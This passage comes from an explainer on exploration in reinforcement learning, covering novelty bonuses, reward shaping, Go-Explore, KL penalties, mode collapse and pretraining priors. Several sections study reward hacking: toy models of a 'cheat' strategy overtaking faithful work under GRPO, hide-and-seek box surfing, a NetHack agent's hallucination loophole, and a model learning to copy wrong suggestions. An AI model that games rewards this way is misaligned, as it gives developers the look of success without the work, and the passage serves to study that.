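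How a bonus measures changes in belief also matters. In another of their examples, an agent can learn four yes-or-no facts at once or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain gives a bonus of four bits for the first option and three for the second. If the bonus is instead the total absolute change in the probabilities, it is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second, because the agent receives a separate bonus for each of the three facts. The best policy under that bonus therefore learns three facts instead of four.

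### Why a bonus can change the final policy

Developers add a bonus to help the agent search, but the agent is trained to earn it like any other reward. Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. One is the exit, which pays 1 and ends the episode. The other leads to a television room, where every step pays a bonus of 0.2 that never fades. A reward that comes one step later is worth 0.9 times as much to the agent. Staying with the television forever is then worth

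0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.2/0.1 = 2,

or twice as much as the exit. More exploration won't help, because the agent can know exactly where the exit is and still do better by watching television.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based shaping, mentioned earlier with the boat race, avoids this problem. If Φ(s) is the potential that the designer assigns to situation s, moving from s to s′ pays

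extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this example. Let the television room have a potential of 2, and the hallway and exit a potential of 0. Entering the room now pays 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Each further step there pays 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and together those losses are worth −1.8 at the moment of entry. Watching forever therefore earns nothing overall. Going in and coming straight out earns 1.8 − 0.9 × 2, which is also nothing, and the exit is still worth 1.

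The same cancellation happens along every path, leaving only the potential of the starting point, which the agent can't change. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same whatever potentials the designer picks, and that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this in every environment. Potentials still affect which places a learning agent tries first, so badly chosen ones can slow its learning.

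Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this form, because they reward the agent for reaching a new place and subtract nothing when it leaves. Count bonuses shrink with repeated visits, so with a limited number of situations and unlimited training, their influence on the best policy would disappear, but real training runs end sooner. If an agent spreads a million steps evenly over 10,000 situations, it visits each one 100 times, and the bonus is still a tenth of its original size.

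### Does success on one hard game carry over?

For years, researchers demonstrated exploration bonuses mainly on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, using the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames of training for each. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Epsilon-greedy did poorly on that game, while the pseudo-counts from 2016 reached about 5,000 points, matching newer methods.

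The advantage mostly disappeared on the other hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference overall between the bonuses and epsilon-greedy, though epsilon-greedy won by a wide margin on Gravitar. On a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than epsilon-greedy on every game but one, while Pathak's bonus and random network distillation matched it. The researchers suggest that better learning algorithms, rather than better exploration, may explain some of the earlier progress on hard games.

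The comparison put random network distillation at a disadvantage by using its bonus without the other techniques from the original paper and training for about a tenth as many frames. Still, it is good evidence against judging a bonus by one game. A bonus large enough to get an agent through Montezuma's Revenge may distract it in a game where the score is already a useful guide.

### Return first, then explore

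*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) identifies two other reasons why bonuses fail. In detachment, an agent uses up the bonus near a promising place, wanders off and forgets how to get back. In derailment, it tries to return but takes so many exploratory actions on the way that it never arrives.

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and the best known route to each. It groups similar places into cells and repeats four steps:

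1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace old routes with better ones.

The original paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), compares this to lighting a house one room at a time, always moving to an adjacent room. In a simulator, the agent can return to an earlier state instantly by restoring a saved copy. If the world is deterministic, it can also replay its stored actions. However, *TopoExplore* (2026) notes that every replayed step takes time the agent could have spent exploring.

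In a second phase, Go-Explore trains a policy on the best routes it found, adding randomness so that the policy can't just memorize a sequence of actions. Novelty guides the search, but the final policy is trained on the game's own reward. This policy averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method.

A test with a simulated robot arm isolated the value of returning. The arm earned a reward only if it put an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as many frames, but it never earned the reward. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves. In some, the arm threw the object onto the shelf, and in others it set the object down gently, but both earned the same reward.

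The definition of a cell still biases Go-Explore. By default, its Atari cells were shrunken, simplified versions of the screen. When the researchers instead defined cells by room, position, level and keys, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million.

### Hide-and-seek

Agents can also give each other new problems to solve. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite rewards, and neither team earned anything for touching objects.

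After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders soon locked the ramps in place in response. The researchers expected no further strategies. But at around 380 million episodes, the seekers began climbing onto boxes and "surfing" them to the shelters, which was possible because the simulator let an agent move a box it was holding even while standing on it.

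In other versions of the world, hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. The surfing seekers' reward stayed the same throughout training, but they could get in more easily with ramps until the hiders locked them away, so a check at 200 million episodes would have found no surfing.

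Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a count bonus and with random network distillation. Agents learned to move boxes when the count covered only box positions, but handled them less when it covered everything the agents could observe. The team judged the skills learned through competition in hide-and-seek far more relevant to humans. But in later tests of memory and building, hide-and-seek training gave agents a modest advantage on only three of five tasks.

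### A walking robot that kept its feet off the ground

Some methods drop the task reward during the search and look only for variety. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, breeds a population of policies and keeps those that behave least like earlier ones. It scores each policy by the average distance between its behaviour and that of its nearest neighbours, on a chosen measure. Their *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) measured behaviour by where a simulated robot ended up in a maze. The maze had dead ends close to the goal, so rewarding closeness led the search into them. Searching with that reward solved the hardest maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39.

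MAP-Elites searches for solutions that are both varied and high-performing. The designer chooses a few measurements of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid, and the algorithm keeps the best performer it finds for each cell. Go-Explore's archive works in a similar way, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Go-Explore searches for new places, whereas MAP-Elites typically searches for new styles of behaviour.

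Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, used MAP-Elites to build a library of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could switch gaits if a leg broke. The algorithm sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. With five levels per foot, the grid had 5^6 = 15,625 cells, and the algorithm kept the fastest gait in each.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which one cell was for walking without any foot contact. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

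The gait satisfied the measurement exactly and violated only the team's unstated assumption that walking requires feet. A search for speed alone would have discarded it once a faster gait appeared. MAP-Elites kept it because no other gait filled that cell, so here the search for diversity led to the loophole.

### Bonuses for language models

Novelty is hard to define for language models because differently worded answers often share a strategy. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to measure it by summarizing each answer as a list of numbers, sorting the lists into cells and counting how many landed in each. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were of little use.

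Researchers have tried many other measures. *Count Counts* (2025) trains a network to estimate the counts, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* measures novelty in the model's internal activity. Other projects reviewed in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) use upper confidence bounds, random network distillation or differences in meaning.

Dai and colleagues settled on the model's surprise at its own answer. Their bonus B is the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens. If every token had a probability of 90 percent, B would be 0.11, and at 50 percent it would be 0.69. Odd wording and nonsense also raise B, so they capped the bonus:

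total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the reward for correctness, κ sets the cap, α scales the surprise and ω is a weight that can fall during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, for example, a correct answer worth 1 can gain at most 0.25. A wrong answer worth −1 can rise only to −0.75, however strange it is.

One experiment trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The model averaged 48.2 percent both with ordinary GRPO and with a bonus that stayed constant throughout training. With a bonus that started strong and then dropped sharply, it averaged 50.6 percent. The gain is modest and comes from one small model, but it is consistent with the hallway example, since the bonus helped only when it was reduced later in training.

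An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many choices, has a similar problem. Suppose answers A and B are correct and earn 1, C is wrong and earns 0, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.2. A policy that always answers A scores 1. One that answers A and B 45 percent of the time each, and C the other 10 percent, scores 0.90 from correct answers plus 0.19 from the bonus, or 1.09. A policy that is wrong a tenth of the time therefore scores higher than one that is always right. Even the best policy under this bonus gives the wrong answer about 0.3 percent of the time.

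GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose building the variety into the task reward. They replace the single reward with several possible ones, sample at least two answers and score the set by its best answer under each possible reward. If one reward gives credit only for A and another only for B, and both are equally likely, the best policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. But the designer has to supply the set of possible rewards, and the method doesn't encourage answers that earn no credit under any of them.

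## Why can an early lead decide which strategy wins?

Each time a strategy earns reward, the agent becomes more likely to use it again, which gives the strategy more chances to earn reward. This feedback can turn a small difference in the exploration prior into a large difference in the trained policy. A model with only two or three strategies is enough to work out when this happens and how long it takes.

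### How fast a strategy grows

Suppose an agent chooses among a fixed list of strategies and keeps a number z_i, called a logit, for each one. The agent picks each strategy with probability p_i proportional to e^(z_i), as in the softmax sampling described earlier.

If strategy j earns r_j on average, the agent's mean reward r̄ is the sum of p_j × r_j. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, move the logits in the direction that raises r̄ fastest. To find that direction, consider a tiny increase in z_i. It raises p_i at rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other probability p_j at rate p_i × p_j. Multiplying each change by the matching reward and adding up gives the growth rate of the logit:

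growth rate of z_i = p_i × r_i − p_i × (sum of p_j × r_j) = p_i(r_i − r̄).

The factor r_i − r̄ is the strategy's advantage, or how much its reward exceeds the agent's current average. The factor p_i appears because the agent learns about a strategy only by sampling it. A strategy with an excellent reward therefore barely gains probability if the agent almost never tries it.

### Two strategies with the same reward

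Suppose strategies A and B both earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. At the start, the agent uses A in 12 percent of attempts, uses B in 8 percent, and fails in the other 80 percent. According to the growth equation, both strategies gain at first, but B peaks at about 22 percent and then declines, even though it still earns full reward every time. When failures are down to 1 percent, A makes up 88.5 percent of attempts and B 10.5 percent, so A is more than 8 times as common as B, up from 1.5 times at the start.

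The proof that the lead keeps growing is short. The logarithm of p_A/p_B equals z_A − z_B, so its growth rate is the difference between the two logits' growth rates:

growth rate of log(p_A/p_B) = p_A(r − r̄) − p_B(r − r̄) = (p_A − p_B)(r − r̄).

Here r is the reward that A and B share. The first factor is positive whenever A is ahead. The second is positive as long as the agent sometimes does something worse, because its mean reward is then below r. So if the ratio starts above 1, it keeps rising.

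*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) was apparently the first paper to prove this. The shorter argument above comes from Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns. Geodesic also applies the equation to motives that lead to the same behaviour and so earn the same reward.

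The result depends on the factor p_i. The replicator equation from evolutionary game theory is similar but lacks this factor. Each logit in effect grows at rate r_i − r̄, so two strategies with the same reward keep a fixed ratio. Researchers disagree about which rule better describes GRPO. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO with growth rates like the replicator equation's and concludes that it roughly preserves the ratio between correct solutions, though nothing restores the ratio if random sampling shifts it. In the same analysis, under STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, the leading solution ends up with all the probability.

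Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, find instead that GRPO widens the gap. In their analysis, the expected change in log(p_A/p_B) at each update is

η × A⁺ × K × (p_A − p_B),

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage that all correct answers share and K is the number of answers in a group. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for GRPO and two related algorithms, GSPO and DAPO, which it finds amplify whatever preference among strategies the model already has. On either description, GRPO does nothing to help the rarer strategy catch up.

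### When the rarer strategy pays more

In 2026 Geodesic simulated an agent that can fail, complete a task faithfully or cheat, with average rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. The faithful strategy earns 0.8 because the imagined model can solve only 80 percent of the tasks, whereas cheating always works. Suppose the agent starts out failing in 80 percent of attempts, working faithfully in 19 percent and cheating in 1 percent. Its mean reward is then 0.162, and the first update looks like this:

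| Strategy | Probability | Reward minus mean | Growth rate of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.80 | −0.162 | −0.130 |
| Faithful | 0.19 | +0.638 | +0.121 |
| Cheat | 0.01 | +0.838 | +0.008 |

The cheat has the larger advantage, but the faithful strategy's logit grows about 14 times as fast because the agent uses it 19 times as often.

Now suppose that the agent no longer fails, and uses the faithful strategy in 99 percent of attempts and the cheat in the rest. The mean reward is 0.802, slightly more than the faithful strategy earns, so the faithful strategy's logit starts to fall at a rate of 0.002 and the cheat's logit rises at the same rate. Training now favours the cheat, but the logits change about 60 times more slowly than the faithful strategy's logit grew early on.

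We can calculate the whole course of training from the equation, measuring time as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. From the starting point in the table, the faithful strategy reaches a 90 percent share after about 13 units of time. By then the cheat's share has fallen to 0.8 percent, and it keeps falling to about 0.13 percent at around 1,100 units. The few remaining failures cause this decline by holding the mean reward below 0.8, which keeps increasing the faithful strategy's share. The cheat's share grows only once failures are less than about half as common as cheats. The two strategies become equally common after about 4,200 units. The takeover is quick, with the cheat's share climbing from 10 to 90 percent within about 70 units.

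A test at any time in the first 3,900 units would have found cheating in no more than about 1 percent of attempts. Training a little longer would have turned this faithful agent into a cheating one, with the same rewards and exploration prior.

The cheat takes longer to take over if it is rarer at the start. In the simpler case without failures, an agent that begins by cheating 1 percent of the time cheats half the time after about 270 units. If it begins at 0.1 percent, it needs about 2,500. The prior determines the order in which the agent learns the strategies and how long each one takes, while the reward determines where the agent ends up. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under this equation every strategy with less than the highest reward eventually vanishes, whatever the starting probabilities.

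Geodesic's simulations show the same pattern. The agent learned to cheat when it started out equally likely to cheat and to work faithfully. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the agent learned the faithful strategy first, but longer training then shifted it towards cheating.

### Chance in the first samples

The equation describes an average over every attempt the agent might make. Real training estimates that average from a limited number of rollouts. If n_i of the G rollouts in a group use strategy i, its logit changes by

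learning rate × (n_i/G) × (r_i − group's mean reward).

A group of eight rollouts has a 7.7 percent chance of containing a cheat, given the starting probabilities in the table. Suppose one such group has five failures, two faithful attempts and one cheat. The cheat's logit grows ten times as much as it would on average. With a very high learning rate of 10, that update raises the cheat's probability from 1 percent to 3.1 percent. If the group had contained a sixth failure instead of the cheat, the cheat's probability would have stayed just under 1 percent. A group of 800 rollouts would contain about eight cheats, so each update would be much closer to the average one.

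Geodesic compared these two situations by simulating many training runs from the same starting point, with two equally good strategies tied. The runs stayed fairly close together with large groups and a low learning rate, but with small groups and a high learning rate they ended far apart, depending on which strategy the agent happened to sample first. With the rewards for failing, working faithfully and cheating, some starting points that led to the faithful strategy on average now led to cheating in some runs.

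If two strategies are equally likely, a group of 16 samples splits evenly between them only about 20 percent of the time. In all other groups, one strategy gets a head start. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy that had three correct answers among its possible outputs. When the policy started with equal probabilities, GRPO made it settle on one of the correct answers, and which one depended on chance.

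A rare strategy can also lose probability without failing. If its probability is far below 1/K, most groups of K answers don't include it. In those groups, its logit stays the same while the logits of other successful strategies rise, so its probability falls. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, which seems too strong for a long run, because even a very rare strategy still appears occasionally, and any of those appearances could raise its probability again.

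Geodesic warns that these toy models "definitely aren't proof" that large language models behave the same way. Its open questions include whether the results would change with many more strategies, with several tasks at once, or with a policy that doesn't use a separate logit for each strategy. The last question matters most for language models, because all their strategies depend on the same network and an update to one can change all the others.

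### When every rollout scores the same

When all the answers in a group score the same, the rewards give GRPO no learning signal, because each reward equals the group mean. *PowerAtlas* (2026), a paper about language models that schedule electricity use and computing, notes that a model therefore doesn't learn to improve its formatting from a group of badly formatted answers that all receive the same penalty. If training includes a KL penalty, the KL term can still change the policy.

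The faithful strategy's reward of 0.8 is an average over tasks. Suppose the model always solves 80 percent of the tasks when it works faithfully and never solves the rest, and each attempt scores 1 or 0. On a solvable task, faithful attempts and cheats all score 1, so GRPO favours neither in a group containing only those attempts. On the other tasks, only a cheat scores, and GRPO strongly reinforces it. In this case, the cheat's entire advantage over faithful work comes from the tasks the model can't solve faithfully.

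### What a KL penalty changes

The equation so far lets the policy move any distance from its starting point. With a KL penalty, the agent maximizes

(sum of p_i × r_i) − β × (sum of p_i × log(p_i/q_i)),

where q_i is the reference model's probability for strategy i and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one strategy to another can't improve the total. That requires r_i − β log(p_i/q_i) to have the same value for every strategy. Solving for p_i gives

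p_i = q_i × e^(r_i/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds between two strategies are therefore

p_1/p_2 = (q_1/q_2) × e^((r_1 − r_2)/β).

The prior now affects the end point as well as the timing, because each strategy's final probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose the reference model's odds of cheating rather than working faithfully are one in a million, and cheating earns 0.2 more. The best policy then depends heavily on β:

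| β | Multiplier, e^(0.2/β) | Final odds of cheating to working faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | about 7 to a million |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | about 1 to 45 |
| 0.0145 | 980,000 | about 1 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 485 million | about 485 to 1 |

As β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, cheating goes from almost absent to almost universal. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) gives the tipping point as the reward difference divided by the logarithm of the prior odds, which here is 0.2/13.8, or about 0.0145. A KL penalty can therefore guard against cheating, but a penalty strong enough to stop a cheat that earns 0.2 more reward may be too weak to stop one that earns 0.5 more.

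These are the odds after perfect, unlimited training. A real agent must first sample the cheat, and if the chance of sampling it is one in a million, a short run may never do so, however small β is.

### Why training collapses onto few kinds of answer

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, such as a kind of answer that a model gives often. In mode collapse, a model that could give several kinds of good answer nearly always gives just one kind. Researchers often blame poor exploration or a weak KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself is usually the cause, because its best solution has only one large peak.

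The paper gives two reasons why an early lead can decide which strategy wins. First, when the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, if one answer earns 0.1 more than another, its odds against the other become about 10^43 times what they were in the reference model. Second, when two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factor cancels, so their final odds match the reference odds however weak the penalty is. If the reference model prefers one correct answer to another by 15 to 1, the best policy does too.

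GX-Chen and colleagues found that the best solution under either form of the KL penalty can have one peak or several, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. This contradicts a common intuition among researchers that the usual "reverse" form favours one peak, while the "forward" form, which swaps the roles of the policy and the reference model, spreads probability over all of them. The abstract of the paper's version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds that the collapse follows "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

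*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that if the reference model gives every action a nonzero probability, the best policy under a KL penalty does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Both results follow from the same formula, but they define collapse differently. The proof rules out only a probability of exactly zero, so an answer can still have a probability of one in 10^43, which is too small for anyone to ever sample it.

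*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the practice of maximizing average reward, with the KL penalty merely pushing against it. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that a rare success counts for more. In the growth equation, this cancels the factor p_i in front of the reward, and the growth rate becomes

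r_i − p_i × (sum of all rewards).

Growth stops when each strategy's probability is proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, the agent would end up working faithfully in 44 percent of attempts and cheating in 56 percent. That is more varied than cheating every time, but the agent still cheats more often than not.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the reward of every answer above a chosen quality threshold. They pick a good answer that the reference model considers likely, and give rarer good answers slightly more reward:

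extra reward = β × (log q of the likely answer − log q of the rarer answer).

If one answer is 15 times as rare as the other and β = 0.01, an extra reward of only 0.027 makes the two equally likely in the best policy. The method would make a rare cheat more likely in the same way if the cheat scored above the threshold.

### Evidence from language models

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They asked it to generate a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. With the adjusted reward, many runs learned to give both answers about equally often.

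The formula for the best policy can't fully explain the ordinary runs, because it predicts that the starting odds stay the same when rewards are equal. The kind of growing lead that Barzdukas et al. and Lochab et al. describe would explain the difference. Random drift would too, especially in any runs that settled on 2.

Losing variety can make a model miss correct answers. Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to penalize uneven use of correct solutions and tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct (pass@64) rose by up to 10 percentage points, while accuracy on a single attempt remained competitive.

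Other mechanisms could make a language model's answers less varied. Tomihari (2026) describes one in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. It involves the network's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes from a text before choosing the next token. In two models, the features of unrelated texts were often similar, with average similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. When training rewards a token in one text, part of the update therefore raises the same token's probability in other texts. Since the model tends to sample tokens that already have high probability, it becomes more confident on those texts too. This spillover doesn't occur in a toy model with separate logits, but it can reduce variety in a language model, so a drop in variety alone is weak evidence that one strategy has outcompeted another.

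Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, avoid the assumption of separate logits. They use the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that someone can recognize from the prompt and answer alone, it states

change in average trait = covariance of w and s.

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. If 40 percent of answers show a trait and an update makes those answers 1.1 times as likely on average, the trait's share rises by 4 percentage points, to 44 percent. A trait can spread without being rewarded directly, as long as it occurs more often in answers that training makes more likely. If no answer shows the trait, s is always 0 and the trait can't spread.

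Soubki and colleagues tested this with a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then measured how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model's answers. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

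Copying suggestions that are right half the time earns an average reward of 0.5 without any arithmetic, twice as much as guessing among four options. Copying was probably an easy early source of reward for a small model that is weak at arithmetic, and the model kept copying when the suggestion was wrong.

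## How do demonstrations and pretraining steer what an agent tries?

The calculations in the last section took the agent's starting probabilities as given. In practice, those probabilities come from what the agent learned earlier. People also bring years of learning to a new task, and one experiment measured how much they rely on it.

### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small game in which a character must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They didn't tell players the goal. They then changed how the game looked, or in one version how its ladders worked, and recruited 120 new players for each version. The shortest route was the same in every version.

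| What changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Empty space looked solid, and no two platforms or ladders matched | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 |
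| All these visual cues were missing | 20 |

Nearly all players who could recognise the key and the door went to the key first, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Without any of the visual cues, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with three times in the original game. So many players gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

The full game was too hard for reinforcement learning agents, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a simpler game, using the curiosity bonus from Pathak and colleagues. People finished that game in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when unfamiliar graphics hid what things were. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases. The only change that slowed it down was making individual platforms and ladders look different from one another, which nearly doubled the time it took. The researchers attribute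 this to the agent's convolutional network, which detects the same patterns anywhere on the screen and so has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike.

Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another game, a robot and a princess stood in a mostly empty space with hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

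### Learning from human games, or from none

DeepMind's game-playing programs show what an agent gains and loses by starting from human examples. AlphaGo played Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Its developers first trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human's next move 57 percent of the time. Then they improved the network by having it play against versions of itself. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

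After self-play, the improved network beat the original imitator in more than 80 percent of their games. But AlphaGo also searched ahead before each move, and the imitator was better at suggesting which moves the search should consider. DeepMind suggested this was because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had trained the stronger network to favour the single best one.

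AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and began by playing at random. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture to imitate human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human opening sequences in the corners, and later played some that people rarely used more often. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that beginners learn in their first lessons.

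Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. Every game has a winner, so even two random players produce a reward to learn from, unlike the robot arm that failed every time. A program given the rules can also search ahead without having seen any human games. Self-play still leaves gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) beat KataGo, a later program trained mainly by self-play, in more than 97 percent of games by getting it to form a ring of stones that they could capture. Presumably KataGo had met few such positions while playing itself.

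AlphaStar (2019) relied far more on human examples. It played StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. DeepMind first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games, then used reinforcement learning. In that second stage, a KL penalty kept its choices close to the imitator's, and it often earned extra reward for following the building order of a sampled human game. The final version placed above 99.8 percent of the game's ranked players, while the imitator alone placed above 84 percent and agents trained without human data did far worse.

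DeepMind's paper gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To discover that aircraft are better, it must build them and use them well, which takes thousands of coordinated steps. Its first attempts with aircraft lose more games than its usual strategy, so it learns from the reward to return to ground units. Human replays let AlphaStar start with a workable version of each strategy. But the penalty for departing from human play also discourages strategies that no human in the data had used, even if they would have won.

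### Language models as guides for other agents

Collecting demonstrations for every new task takes a lot of work. A pretrained language model can supply some of the same knowledge by suggesting what an agent should try. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called ELLM in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. They gave a language model a written description of the agent's surroundings and asked it for sensible goals. The agent earned a bonus when a description of what it had just done closely matched one of those goals. In Crafter, a simpler, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way unlocked more achievements than agents given novelty bonuses.

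Unlike a count bonus, this bonus probably won't reward an agent for rearranging chairs, because a language model would rarely suggest doing so. But the agent also gets no bonus for useful actions that the language model doesn't suggest, or for anything that the written descriptions leave out.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge events instead of proposing goals. The researchers showed the model pairs of messages from NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, and asked which described the better outcome for a player. They then trained a second network to turn those preferences into a reward. An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. However, many steps in NetHack produce no message, so the language model could not rank those steps.

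In one task, the agent also earned a task reward for reaching a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. It learned to skip the journey by eating something that made it hallucinate, so that monsters looked like other creatures. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the game counted the task as complete. The language model's preferences had helped the agent explore a game where rewards are rare, and the agent found a loophole in the task reward.

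### Two similar models that learned differently

When the agent is itself a language model, its pretraining determines which ways of reasoning it tries. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both trained on Countdown, the number puzzle described in the first section, with the same reinforcement learning recipe. Their scores were similarly low at the start, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

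The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. As Qwen's score climbed, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama rarely did either at any stage.

The discovery formula shows why these two habits help in a puzzle like this. Suppose each combination of numbers has a 5 percent chance of reaching the target. A model that tries one combination and stops succeeds 5 percent of the time. A model that checks each result and tries again after a miss, for up to ten tries in one answer, succeeds about 40 percent of the time. The second model earns reward far more often, and the reward reinforces the habit of trying again.

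To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked puzzles that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well after fine-tuning on examples that showed the same habits but always ended in a wrong answer. Examples with empty or meaningless reasoning didn't help, even when they were just as long, and Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent. Wrong answers could hardly have taught Llama the solutions, so the fine-tuning must have helped by changing how it searched.

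When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened goal-setting and working backwards. Yet each of the weakened habits persisted when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. So whether a habit survived training depended partly on which others the model had available.

The fine-tuning examples were all Countdown puzzles, so the team also continued Llama's pretraining on a broader source, 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages chosen because they contained the four habits. After reinforcement learning, this model performed about as well as Qwen, while a model trained on similar pages without the habits improved little. This is strong evidence that the habits cause faster learning on Countdown, where trying and checking many combinations works well. Gandhi and colleagues expect the principle to apply to other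 tasks but think different habits may matter there.

### Which part of the pretraining data wins?

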